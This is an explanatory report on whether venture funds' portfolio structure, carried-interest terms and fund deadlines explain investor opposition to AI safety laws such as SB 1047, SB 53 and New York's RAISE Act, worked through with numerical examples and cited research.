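# Venture Capital Portfolio Structure and Investor Lobbying on AI Safety Rules

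## Venture funds, AI safety rules and the claim that links them

A venture capital (VC) firm pools money from institutions and wealthy people in a fund and buys shares in startups, which are young private companies, most with little revenue. Fewer than one in four hundred new businesses gets venture capital, yet venture-backed companies made up 47% of stock-market listings between 1995 and 2018, according to *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023).

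AI safety rules are legal duties on AI developers, such as testing, incident reporting, published safety plans or liability, that are meant to prevent serious harm. American legislators have debated such rules for the most capable models since 2024. Some venture investors have publicly opposed them, some have supported them, and many have said nothing.

One explanation for venture investors' opposition to AI safety rules is the structure of their funds. Venture funds earn most of their profit from a few investments, must return money within a set period, and now hold much of their value in AI companies. If these features explain the opposition, an investor's portfolio should predict its position on the rules. No published study tests that claim as a whole, so any assessment has to rely on arithmetic, data on related questions and a few well-documented disputes.

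### How a venture fund works

A venture fund's money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, mutual funds and university endowments, which commit a sum at the start. General partners run the firm, pick the startups, sit on boards and decide when to sell. They also decide whether the firm takes a political stance, and limited partners usually get no vote on it.

General partners usually earn a fee of about 2% of the fund each year, plus carried interest, typically 20% of the fund's profit. On a $500 million fund, the fee comes to $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years (somewhat less in practice, since many funds cut the fee once they stop making new investments). If the fund returns $1.5 billion, the profit is $1 billion and the general partners take $200 million of it. If it returns $450 million, the limited partners lose $50 million, and the general partners get no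 carried interest but keep their fees. As Broughman and Wansley point out, carried interest begins only once returns exceed the capital that investors committed. General partners therefore share in the fund's profits but not its losses, except on money they invested themselves.

A fund usually lasts about ten years, with a year or two of extensions if the limited partners agree. The general partners buy their first stakes in the early years and look for exits in the later ones, through sales or stock-market listings that turn shares into cash. Most firms raise a new fund every few years, so one firm may run several at once, and its oldest may need an exit next year while its newest has a decade left. These differences matter for politics because the firm lobbies, but the shares belong to its funds.

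Startups raise money in rounds, each of which pays for twelve to twenty-four months. An existing investor has no duty to join the next round but typically has the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage. If a fund owns 10% of a company that then sells new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total, the fund's stake drops to 8% if it buys none of them. To stay at 10%, it must buy a tenth of the new shares, which costs $20 million at a valuation of $1 billion. General partners make these follow-on investments mostly in companies that are doing well, so even a fund that began with thirty equal investments can end with much of its money in two or three companies.

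The fund's profit will be even more lopsided. According to Broughman and Wansley, a fund's success depends on one or two "home runs", companies that return at least ten times what the fund invested in them.

### How investors reach lawmakers

A venture firm can hire its own lobbyists. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the spending and the issues raised, but not the side taken. The Act covers only federal lobbying, so a firm that lobbied against a California or New York bill will appear, if anywhere, in that state's own register.

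Firms also work through trade associations such as the National Venture Capital Association. An association has to take positions that its members can accept, and outsiders cannot tell which members pushed for a position, which disagreed with it, and which never thought about it.

Portfolio companies are a third channel. The VC firm that leads a funding round usually gets to appoint a director, so general partners are often present when a startup decides whether to lobby. But Broughman and Wansley cite evidence that founders now control their boards more often, and own more of their companies, than in earlier decades. When a startup lobbies against a bill, the filing doesn't show whether the idea came from its investors or its founder.

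Public letters are the clearest record of a position because the signatories name a bill and say whether they support or oppose it. They also cost almost nothing to produce. Venture investors wrote several about the bills described below.

Individual partners at venture firms can donate to candidates. Federal law caps these donations, and the Federal Election Commission publishes them with the donor's employer. Investors can also give to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. A contribution to a super PAC set up to influence AI law is much stronger evidence of motive than a donation to a candidate, which may have nothing to do with AI. It can also be thousands of times larger.

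### The rules in dispute

Most of the argument concerns two California bills, a New York statute and a federal effort to override state laws. The table gives their status in early December 2026. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion.

| Measure | Status | Who it binds, and the threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
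| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and developers who fine-tune such models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, with a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days |
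| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same two thresholds as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a filing that names large owners |
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed 11 December 2025 | Federal agencies; no threshold for developers | Challenge state AI laws and discourage states from keeping them |
| White House framework | Non-binding proposal of March 2026 | Nobody; it contains recommendations to Congress | None; it asks Congress to preempt burdensome state laws |

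SB 1047 was the most demanding of these for developers. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dates Governor Gavin Newsom's veto to 29 September. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) archives the text. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost the first time and 30% after that. For a training run costing $100 million,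 the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. A California State Assembly committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish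 a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

New York's law is nearly identical. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, regardless of how much the model cost to train.

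The amending bill, also published by the New York State Senate, has two clauses that directly concern investors. The first excludes lost share value from property damage, so a collapse in a developer's stock cannot by itself make an incident count as a billion-dollar catastrophe under the Act. The second requires a privately held large developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. If the state releases those lists, researchers will have an official record of some venture holdings that they now piece together from press reports, though it will not include funds with smaller stakes.

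SB 1047 could have affected an investor far more than its successors, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it could have stopped a product from shipping. The main burdens of the successors are staff time and a fine that is small compared with $500 million of revenue. Opposition to SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence about attitudes to the other two.

The thresholds also leave out nearly every startup. A company that builds a legal-research tool on another company's model doesn't train with anywhere near 10^26 operations and has no obligations under either statute. If exposure is the share of portfolio value in companies that a rule would bind, a VC firm could hold two hundred such companies and have no direct exposure to either law. The firm might still worry about future rules, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update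 the definitions, and legislators wrote in SB 53 that further legislation may be needed later for smaller companies.

### Preemption

Preemption is when a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Congress failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws before the president acted in December 2025, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

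*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order published in the Federal Register, imposes no duties on AI developers. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with listed laws become ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. The order also directs two officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

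President Trump justified the order partly by the burden that fifty different state regimes would place on startups. That argument has some force against broad laws such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the order names, but little against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because few startups come near their thresholds.

The draft became the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March. Its passage on frontier models recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what those models can do. This duty would fall on agencies rather than developers. The framework also recommends that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. The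 recommendations are not binding, as *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) explains.

Congress has since produced drafts but has not passed a preemption statute. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that dozens of AI measures were before the two chambers. The state laws stand in the meantime, and the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

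Support for preemption often goes with opposition to safety rules, but an investor can hold one position without the other. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. An investor who backs that draft wants preemption and a stricter rule than anything in SB 53, while another investor may want preemption with nothing to replace the state laws.

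Some drafts fall in between. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A federal standard can also be useful to developers without displacing state law. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, state officials may let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. So any record of investors' views needs separate entries for the safety duty and for the level of government that sets it.

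### Three hypotheses

"Portfolio structure explains opposition" bundles together three claims that could be true or false independently.

1. Skewed returns. The more an investor's profit depends on a few extreme successes, the more likely it is to oppose a rule that might delay or shrink one of them. If this is right, early-stage funds should oppose such rules more often than lenders or buyout funds with the same amount of money in AI.
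2. Short timelines. The sooner an investor must turn its shares into cash, the more likely it is to oppose a rule that slows products or exits. A fund in its eighth year should then be more hostile than an endowment that holds the same shares directly and can wait.
3. Concentrated AI holdings. The larger the share of an investor's portfolio in AI companies, the more likely it is to oppose AI safety rules. Here the wording needs care, because value in AI generally and value in companies that a given rule binds can differ enormously, as the thresholds show.

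The first has the most developed theory behind it. Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors, who can spread their risk over many companies, push founders towards riskier strategies than founders would choose alone, and that outsiders bear some of the resulting harm without compensation. One such strategy is to sell a product that breaks the law in the hope that its popularity will get the law changed. But their model covers what investors want from founders, and does not test whether the same investors act on that preference when they lobby legislators.

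The third could even be reversed, because an investor with a large stake in an established developer might welcome a rule that the developer already meets and that its rivals would find expensive to meet.

A typical AI-focused venture fund has all three features, so finding that such funds oppose a bill more often than other investors do would fit every hypothesis on the list. Investors with only some of these features would help distinguish between the hypotheses. Examples are a biotechnology fund with skewed returns and a ten-year life but hardly any AI holdings, and a technology company that has put billions into one AI developer but has no fund to wind up.

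### Position, action and spending

"Opposes" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an investor disagrees with a rule, perhaps privately, or that it acts on that disagreement by signing a letter, joining a coalition or hiring a lobbyist. Investors that act may spend anything from nothing to many millions of dollars.

A venture firm's opinion of a bill, its public position and its lobbying spending are poor evidence of one another. A general partner who dislikes a bill may do nothing because other firms are already fighting it or because the firm has no policy staff. A silent firm may therefore be indifferent, supportive or opposed, and counting silent firms as neutral can make investors look more or less divided than they are. Spending depends heavily on firm size. Firms usually pay for lobbyists out of fee income, and at a 2% fee, a firm managing $40 billion collects a hundred times as much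 as one managing $400 million, so it can spend far more while caring no more about the bill. Federal lobbying reports also omit the side taken, so a firm that spent $1 million supporting a rule and one that spent $1 million opposing it can file reports that look the same.

The hypotheses may explain some outcomes better than others. Concentrated holdings might explain which investors pay for a campaign, since those with more at stake have more reason to pay. They might not explain which side those investors take.

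## Theory: how skewed returns and profit shares change the cost of a safety rule

The first hypothesis, about skewed returns, draws on both the uneven results of a venture fund's companies and the formula for paying its general partners. These are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite effects.

### The risk-seeking model

Broughman and Wansley think venture investors want a bolder strategy than founders do. A founder usually has most of her wealth and her career tied up in one company, so she may lose nearly everything if a gamble fails. The fund would lose only one of its many investments, and its limited partners hold venture capital as a small part of much larger portfolios. Legal scholars long saw investors as a restraint on founders instead. In their account, a founder whose shares pay off only if the company does well might gamble, and investors took board seats partly to stop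 that.

In their worked example, a startup needs $20 million, which investors supply in two rounds of $10 million. After the first round, the founder chooses a cautious or a bold strategy. Two chance events follow, each with even odds, so either strategy has four equally likely results. The cautious strategy leaves the company worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, for an average of $33 million. The bold one leaves it worth nothing in two cases, $50 million in the third and $150 million in the fourth, for an average of $50 million.

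A diversified investor prefers the strategy with the higher average payout. The founder is more averse to risk. The model sets her satisfaction equal to the square root of her payout, so four times the money makes her only twice as satisfied. If she and the investor both hold ordinary shares, she picks the cautious strategy, even though the bold one would raise her average payout by about 74%.

Investors can change the founder's choice through the contract. They usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back before she gets anything. If the first $20 million goes to the investors, she gets nothing from a company worth $12 million or $20 million. The cautious strategy then loses most of its appeal, and in the example she chooses the bold one instead.

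They can also reward her with favours that no contract mentions. An investor might let her sell some shares early, keep her on as chief executive after a bad year, or find her a new job if the company fails. In the example, an early sale of $2 million of stock, available if the company is doing well, leaves her average payout at $30 million but reduces the amount she would give up to escape the uncertainty from $17.25 million to $14.79 million. By the second round, the investor has seen which strategy she chose and can choose to offer the sale only if it was the bold one.

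These figures are illustrative, and Broughman and Wansley say that other figures could produce different results. They consider only cases in which the bold strategy has the higher average value, so risk-taking always raises the company's average value in their model. The model leaves out effects on anyone outside the company. They argue separately, at the end, that society bears uncompensated risk. Some harms will occur only after the investors have sold their shares, and others will fall on outsiders because the company responsible cannot pay.

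Several of the bold strategies they describe involve the law, such as neglecting compliance while growing. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, advises founders to "let fires burn", meaning to ignore long-term risks until they threaten the company's survival. He makes an exception for synthetic biology, where he accepts the need for tighter risk management. Zenefits, an insurance startup, let unlicensed staff sell insurance until regulators in Washington state investigated. A partner at the VC firm Andreessen Horowitz who sat on Zenefits' board had told the founder to hire five times as many salespeople as he planned. This is evidence that an investor demanded faster growth, but not that the investor demanded that the company break the law.

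Another strategy is to break a law in the hope of changing it, which legal scholars call regulatory entrepreneurship. The company often sells below cost to win customers quickly, and when regulators act, it asks those customers to sign petitions. Uber and Airbnb succeeded this way. Aereo, which supplied antennas for watching broadcast television online, lost in the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November. This range of outcomes is frightening for a founder, but a fund with twenty companies can tolerate it.

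An investor who fights a bill before it passes is doing normal lobbying, which Broughman and Wansley distinguish from regulatory entrepreneurship. The payoffs are similar, though, because both cost a modest amount now and return a lot only if one of the fund's companies grows large enough for the law to matter.

### A fund with twenty investments

In this example, which leaves out fees for now, a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Half the companies fail completely and one returns forty times the investment. That return is within the range for good funds. Broughman and Wansley cite data that put the best investment's return at about twentyfold in a successful fund and seventyfold in an outstanding one.

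| Result | Companies | Invested | Returned | General partners' loss if a rule cuts this value by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $50m | $0 | $0 |
| 1x | 6 | $30m | $30m | $0.6m |
| 3x | 3 | $15m | $45m | $0.9m |
| 40x | 1 | $5m | $200m | $4m |
| Total | 20 | $100m | $275m | $5.5m |

The fund's profit is $175 million, and the general partners take 20% of it, or $35 million, as carried interest. A rule that cuts the winner's value by 10% costs the fund $20 million and the partners $4 million. A rule that cuts the value of the other nineteen companies by 10% costs the partners $1.5 million. Even a rule that destroyed all nineteen would cost them only $15 million. If the winner failed instead, the fund would return $75 million on its $100 million and the partners would get no carried interest.

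Fees shrink these figures without changing their proportions. If fees take $20 million of the fund, the other $80 million earns the same multiples. If the partners' share is calculated on profit after fees, carried interest comes to $24 million, and the two losses become $3.2 million and $1.2 million.

General partners therefore have good reason to judge a rule by its effect on their best company. In *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Elizabeth Pollman writes that investors running a portfolio often care less about losses at individual firms than about missing an enormous success.

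This makes a threshold less reassuring. A rule that costs each of the fund's twenty companies $200,000 costs the fund at most $4 million and the partners at most $0.8 million. A rule that exempts the nineteen smaller companies but takes 10% off the value of the winner costs the partners $4 million. When the fund first invests, nobody knows which company will be the winner, so a rule that applies only to very large companies could end up costing any of them.

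That gives an early-stage investor a better reason to oppose SB 53 or the RAISE Act than any burden on today's startups, but still a weak one, because those laws cost a very large company so little. If the fund owns a tenth of a winner worth $2 billion, the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a repeat violation, $3 million, would cost the fund $300,000 and its general partners $60,000. To take 10% off the company's value, a rule would probably have to delay or block its main product, as SB 1047 could have done.

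A rule's cost to investors also depends on whether it arrives before or after they invest. In the risk-seeking model, many investors compete for a few good startups, so investors only break even on average and the founder keeps the surplus. Her average payout is $30 million if the company pursues the bold strategy and $13 million if she and a founder-friendly investor hold ordinary shares and she pursues the cautious one. The investors' average is $20 million either way. So if a law already required caution when they signed, the founder would bear the whole cost by giving up a larger share of her company for the same money. Real competition is less perfect, but investors can certainly pay less for a company that faces a known rule, whereas they cannot reduce the price of shares they already own. We should therefore expect a fund to resist a rule much more strongly if it affects the fund's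 existing winner than if it will apply to companies the fund has yet to invest in.

### Carried interest as an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. If the market price rises above that level the holder profits, and if it falls the holder just lets the option lapse. CFA Institute's *Valuing a Private Equity Carried Interest as a Call Option* (2018) summarises research that treats carried interest in the same way. For the twenty-company fund, with proceeds of P million dollars,

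carried interest = 20% × (P − 100) if P is above 100, and zero otherwise.

The profit line is at $100 million because most American early-stage funds have to return only investors' paid-in capital before managers take a share of profits. Buyout funds usually also owe investors a minimum annual return, often 8%, but the law firm Cooley reports that such terms are much less common in early-stage venture capital. Phalippou (2025), in *The Trillion Dollar Bonus of Private Capital Fund Managers*, found a median minimum return of zero for American early-stage funds raised in the 2000s and 0.5% for those raised in the 2010s.

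This formula rewards partners for gambling when a fund is close to the profit line. If the fund were certain to return exactly $100 million, the partners would receive no carried interest. They could instead steer its companies towards a strategy with even odds of returning $50 million or $130 million. The average return would fall to $90 million, but the partners would have an even chance of collecting 20% of a $30 million profit, which is worth $3 million to them on average. A safety rule that prevented the gamble would, on average, save the fund $10 million and cost its general partners $3 million. The general partners might therefore oppose a rule that their limited partners should welcome.

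Something like this may have happened at Good Technology, a mobile-security startup. In March 2015 it received an offer of $825 million, which its board turned down, hoping for a stock-market listing at $1 billion or more. One investor director said he would not sell for less than $1.5 billion. Six months later the company sold for $425 million, of which ordinary shareholders received $40 million. They sued, claiming that the investor directors had refused to proceed with a listing because it would not have earned them carried interest. The judge thought the evidence strong enough for a trial, and wrote that the directors' interests might have made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". The parties settled for $52 million, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

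Limited partners ask general partners to invest in the fund themselves to curb this problem, according to *Skin in the game, wealth and risk-taking* (Bienz, Thorburn and Walz, 2018). A small stake does not help much in the example above. General partners who had supplied 5% of the money would bear $0.5 million of the $10 million average loss and still come out well ahead. They would need to supply about 23% before the gamble stopped being profitable for them, assuming they owe no carried interest on their own money.

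The incentive to gamble disappears when the fund is far above the profit line. If the fund is heading for $275 million, the partners expect $35 million. If it instead had even odds of ending at $235 million or $315 million, they would get $27 million or $43 million, which still averages $35 million. In this range, they bear a fifth of any gain or loss. The $4 million loss in the twenty-company example is therefore just 20% of the fund's loss, with no option effect, and a partner in this position should weigh a rule much as an ordinary shareholder would.

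Such a partner might even become cautious. Brisley (2004) argues that executives may become more risk-averse once their stock options are far in profit, because the options no longer protect them much against a fall in the share price. A general partner who expects $35 million, nearly all of it from one company, has a similar reason to protect that money. A rule that made a disaster at that company less likely could appeal to the partner even if it somewhat slowed the company's growth.

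Phalippou estimates that between 64% and 70% of the venture funds raised from 2000 to 2019, depending on the region, are earning carried interest. Among the remaining third, the general partners of a fund well below the threshold have no carried interest to lose, however a rule affects the fund's best company. Phalippou also tested how total carried interest would change if funds' unsold holdings were worth less than reported. Cuts of 10% to 25% made little difference, and a cut of 90% removed about half of the total. But those totals cover all private funds, with buyouts earning more than half of the carried interest, and much of the value was already cash, so they are weak evidence about a venture fund whose profit is almost all in one unsold AI company.

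Some funds have further thresholds at higher returns. In Cooley's 2026 survey of fund terms, 34% of funds had some form of premium carry, usually a higher percentage once returns pass a set multiple. For example, a fund might pay its general partners 20% of profit at first, then 25% of all profit once it has returned 2.5 times its capital, measured before carried interest. The higher rate usually comes with a catch-up, in which the partners receive every dollar past that point until they have their full 25%. The twenty-company fund returns 2.75 times its capital, so under these terms its partners would get $43.75 million. If a safety rule cut the winner's value by 10%, proceeds would fall to $255 million, and the partners would still be in the catch-up, with $35 million. The rule would cost them $8.75 million, more than twice as much as under a flat 20%. General partners with these terms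 therefore have an unusually strong interest in any rule that could push their fund back towards a threshold.

The argument so far assumes that the current fund is the only one. Most general partners hope to raise another and earn more fees, and their record affects whether they can. In the model in *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?* (Buchner and Wagner, 2017), managers who considered only the current fund had an incentive to take excessive risks. When they also considered later funds, the incentive depended on their ability, and skilled managers did better by reducing risk. This may not carry over to venture capital, where limited partners may forgive failures more readily than a lack of big successes. In the Good Technology case, a colleague reassured one of the investor directors by email that "it only takes a few great wins to make a great fund".

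### Harm that the fund does not pay for

So far the gains and losses have all fallen on the fund and its companies. Now suppose the fund owns the whole of one company and can push it towards a bolder strategy. The strategy raises the chance of a 40x outcome, worth $200 million, from 10% to 15%, so the fund gains $10 million on average. It also adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected loss of $20 million. Society as a whole is therefore $10 million worse off on average.

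The fund gains overall because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts. If the accident bankrupts the company, the fund loses only its stake. A 1% chance of losing a company worth $200 million costs the fund at most $2 million on average, so it still gains about $8 million.

In the conflict over carried interest, general partners may profit at their limited partners' expense when the fund is near the profit line. Here both are on the same side, because the limited partners receive four-fifths of the gain and are equally safe from the harm. This conflict would also exist in a fund that paid no carried interest, or in a family-owned chemical company. A founder might have refused the bold strategy because an accident would destroy everything she had, but the venture fund adds a diversified owner with a reason to overcome her caution.

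The calculation also leaves out a successful company's benefits to others. If each 40x success gave customers $200 million of benefit beyond what they paid, the extra five percentage points would be worth another $10 million, and society would break even. Benefits of that size are plausible. In *Adventure Capital*, Pollman cites an estimate that venture-backed companies account for 92% of research and development spending among American public companies founded since 1968, though she also argues that such startups create social costs that are hard for the law to address.

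Whether the bold strategy is worth its risk to society depends on the probability of an accident, which nobody can measure for advanced AI. Assuming no benefit to customers, society breaks even at 0.5%. An investor who believes the probability is 0.1% will think that a rule against the strategy destroys $8 million of value, and can oppose it in good conscience. Someone who believes it is 5% will think that investor reckless. Opposition to a rule therefore does not by itself show that an investor knows of a danger and is passing it on to others.

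Liability would make the company bear some of the harm, but only as much as it can pay. A company worth $200 million cannot pay $2 billion. It can lose at most its entire value, which the fund's $8 million gain already takes into account. Liability would cancel the fund's original $10 million gain only if the company could pay at least $1 billion. Liability should therefore restrain a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars much better than a small startup. That narrows the gap between private and social interest for the large developers with the heaviest duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, unless a catastrophe causes more harm than even they can pay for.

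Compulsory insurance would do more. A premium covering the full expected harm would be $20 million, twice what the fund gains from the bold strategy, so the fund would abandon that strategy. But an insurer would have to estimate the 1% probability without any past catastrophes of this kind to learn from.

Reputation may matter more to the fund's other holdings than to the company that caused the accident, which may no longer exist. Venture investors can spread the risk that one company fails, but Broughman and Wansley point out that investors remain exposed to shocks that hit the whole industry. A serious AI accident could be such a shock, even if it happened at a company outside the fund's portfolio. Suppose a fund has AI holdings worth $200 million and there is a 4% chance that an accident at a rival company will halve their value. The expected loss is $4 million. A rule that halved the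 chance of the accident would reduce that loss by $2 million, so it would be worth supporting if it cost the fund less than $2 million, or 1% of the holdings' value. A fund with a large AI portfolio could therefore favour strict rules for selfish reasons.

A fund that sells its shares before the accident avoids all of these costs, unless the buyers saw the danger and paid less. A disclosure law therefore creates a stronger incentive for safety than its fines alone would. The reports that SB 53 requires might lead buyers to pay less for shares in a careless developer and more for shares in a careful one.

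### Rules that raise a winner's value

The twenty-company example shows losses because it assumes that a safety rule makes the winner less valuable, but a rule could also make it more valuable. A hospital or a bank may hesitate to rely on an AI system whose safety it cannot judge, and a legal duty on the developer to test and report might persuade it to buy. If compliance took 2% off the developer's value and the extra sales added 5%, the fund's $200 million stake would gain $6 million and the general partners $1.2 million.

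A rule can also hold back competitors. Much of the cost of a safety programme is fixed, so $5 million a year is trivial for a developer with $5 billion of revenue but a serious expense for one with $50 million. Broughman and Wansley describe a related advantage for companies that defy the law: they can grow while legal risk keeps cautious rivals out of the market, and those rivals may struggle to dislodge them later. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small challengers, which limits how much these laws can help an established developer against its competitors. Such a developer would gain more from a rule with a lower threshold, or from one that bound a large rival with weaker safety practices.

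Two funds with exactly the results in the table can have opposite interests in the same safety rule. Suppose one fund's winner is a developer that already tests its models and publishes safety plans, and the other's is that developer's main rival. A new rule requires the rival to do the same, which raises the first company's value by 5% and lowers the rival's by 10%. The first fund's general partners gain $2 million and the second's lose $4 million. The funds have equally skewed returns and take the same share of profit, and both have more at stake in this rule than in one that cuts the value of their other nineteen companies by 10%. Skewed returns explain why both would care about the rule, but predicting which side each takes requires knowing which company is its winner and how the rule would affect that company.

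## Theory: fund timelines, concentrated holdings and the decision to pay for lobbying

An AI safety rule can hurt an investor by lowering the price of a company or by delaying its sale. To compare money received at different dates, investors use a discount rate, which is the yearly return they require for waiting. At a 20% rate, $120 million next year is worth $100 million today. A one-year delay therefore cuts the present value of a sale by 16.7% (1 − 1/1.2), more than a 10% cut in the sale price would.

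The best company in the twenty-company fund is worth $200 million. Delaying its sale by a year costs $33 million in present value, and a 10% price cut costs $20 million. If the company sells a year late at the same price, the general partners still collect $35 million of carried interest, since most early-stage funds owe their investors no minimum annual return. But the delay reduces the present value of that $35 million to $29.2 million, so the general partners lose $5.8 million, compared with $4 million from the price cut.

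The price cut is worse than a year's delay if the investor's discount rate is below about 11%. An endowment that discounts at 7%, for example, loses only 6.5% from the delay. A fund that is short of time should therefore prefer a tax on AI models to a requirement for approval before release, while a patient owner might prefer the approval requirement.

Delay also lowers a fund's annual return. A 40x exit yields about 59% a year if it takes eight years and about 51% if it takes nine. Limited partners look at the annual rate as well as the multiple, and they want cash. *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that limited partners had paid $169 billion more into venture funds since 2022 than they had received, and that new funds were taking much longer to raise as a result. A late exit could leave a firm with a smaller next fund and lower fees.

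These figures apply if the company is worth no more after the extra year. If its value grows by 20% in that time, the delay costs the fund nothing at a 20% discount rate. That could happen if a rule delayed a stock-market listing but not the product. If a rule delayed the product, the company would lose a year of sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't make developers wait for permission. If the paperwork caused a one-month delay, it would cost about 1.5% of the company's value at the same discount rate.

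### Harm after the exit

Suppose a fund plans to sell a $200 million stake in an AI developer next year. There is a 5% chance that an accident after the sale will halve the developer's value, so the expected loss on the stake is $5 million. A safety rule would eliminate this risk but reduce the stake's value by $2 million. An investor who planned to keep the shares would support the rule. The fund will have sold its stake before any accident, so it is $2 million better off without the rule, provided the buyers don't know about the risk.

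If the buyers do know, they will pay $5 million less, and the fund has the same reason to support the rule as a permanent owner. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) argues more generally that a fund's deadline should not affect its choices if it can always sell at fair value. The deadline matters when insiders know much more than buyers and buyers learn slowly.

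Some outsiders are well informed about venture funds. *Credible commitment and the cost of venture debt* (2025) finds that lenders charge a startup more interest when the fund behind it will be older when the loan falls due, since an old fund is less likely to help repay it. But a gap in a developer's safety testing is harder to discover than a fund's age, and the developer itself may not have noticed it. People who buy shares from existing holders of a private company may know even less than lenders. Stanford and colleagues describe opaque prices in that market, where only buyers with enough scale and access obtain full information.

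Even perfectly informed buyers will lower their price only for harm that the company is likely to pay for, through lawsuits, lost customers or stricter rules. Any owner who cares only about money ignores the rest, with or without a deadline.

### Research on ageing funds

Barrot studied 3,435 funds from 1980 to 2010 and found that funds more than three years old chose companies 3.5 years older than those younger funds chose. Corporate venture funds and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds and usually have no closing date, did not show this pattern. A fund's closing date is therefore a more likely cause than its age. The most experienced managers shifted the most toward older companies, and Barrot thinks they were probably serving their limited partners well, given a contract that required an exit by a set date.

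A deadline can also distort how general partners treat companies they already own. *VC funds* (Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea, 2010) models a general partner who learns midway how good a project is and how long it will take, while the limited partners don't. The general partner keeps bad projects going and may stop monitoring good ones that are likely to run late. If careful safety testing delays a good product, the companies that test most might get the least attention from their investors, though the model is not about safety.

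The best evidence of pressure to sell comes from prices. Bian, Li and Nigro, in *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups*, found that startups sold when the fund was between 11 and 13 years old fetched almost 30% less than similar startups sold at other times. When the fund was two years away from turning 12, the discount was about 16%. The discount may instead arise because funds sell their best companies first and are left with the worst. Bian and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but the discount persisted when they controlled for the startups' revenue. The buyers' own share prices also rose unusually on these deals, as one would expect if they had found a bargain.

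A fund that accepts 30% less today instead of the full price in a year has a discount rate of about 43%. This estimate is rough, because some of the 30% may reflect asset quality and a fund rarely has such a clear choice. Still, it suggests that the 20% used above may greatly understate an old fund's discount rate.

Researchers disagree about whether exit pressure also affects stock-market listings, which matters because the largest AI exits are listings. *Last Exit Before Toll* (Bhattacharya and Ince, 2012) found that both listings and sales happened sooner for companies backed by funds near maturity. *Venture capital exit pressure and venture exit* (Yao and O'Neill, 2022) found faster acquisitions and liquidations but no effect on listings. Its sample was 219 makers of surgical devices, which may have had to wait for regulators whatever their investors wanted.

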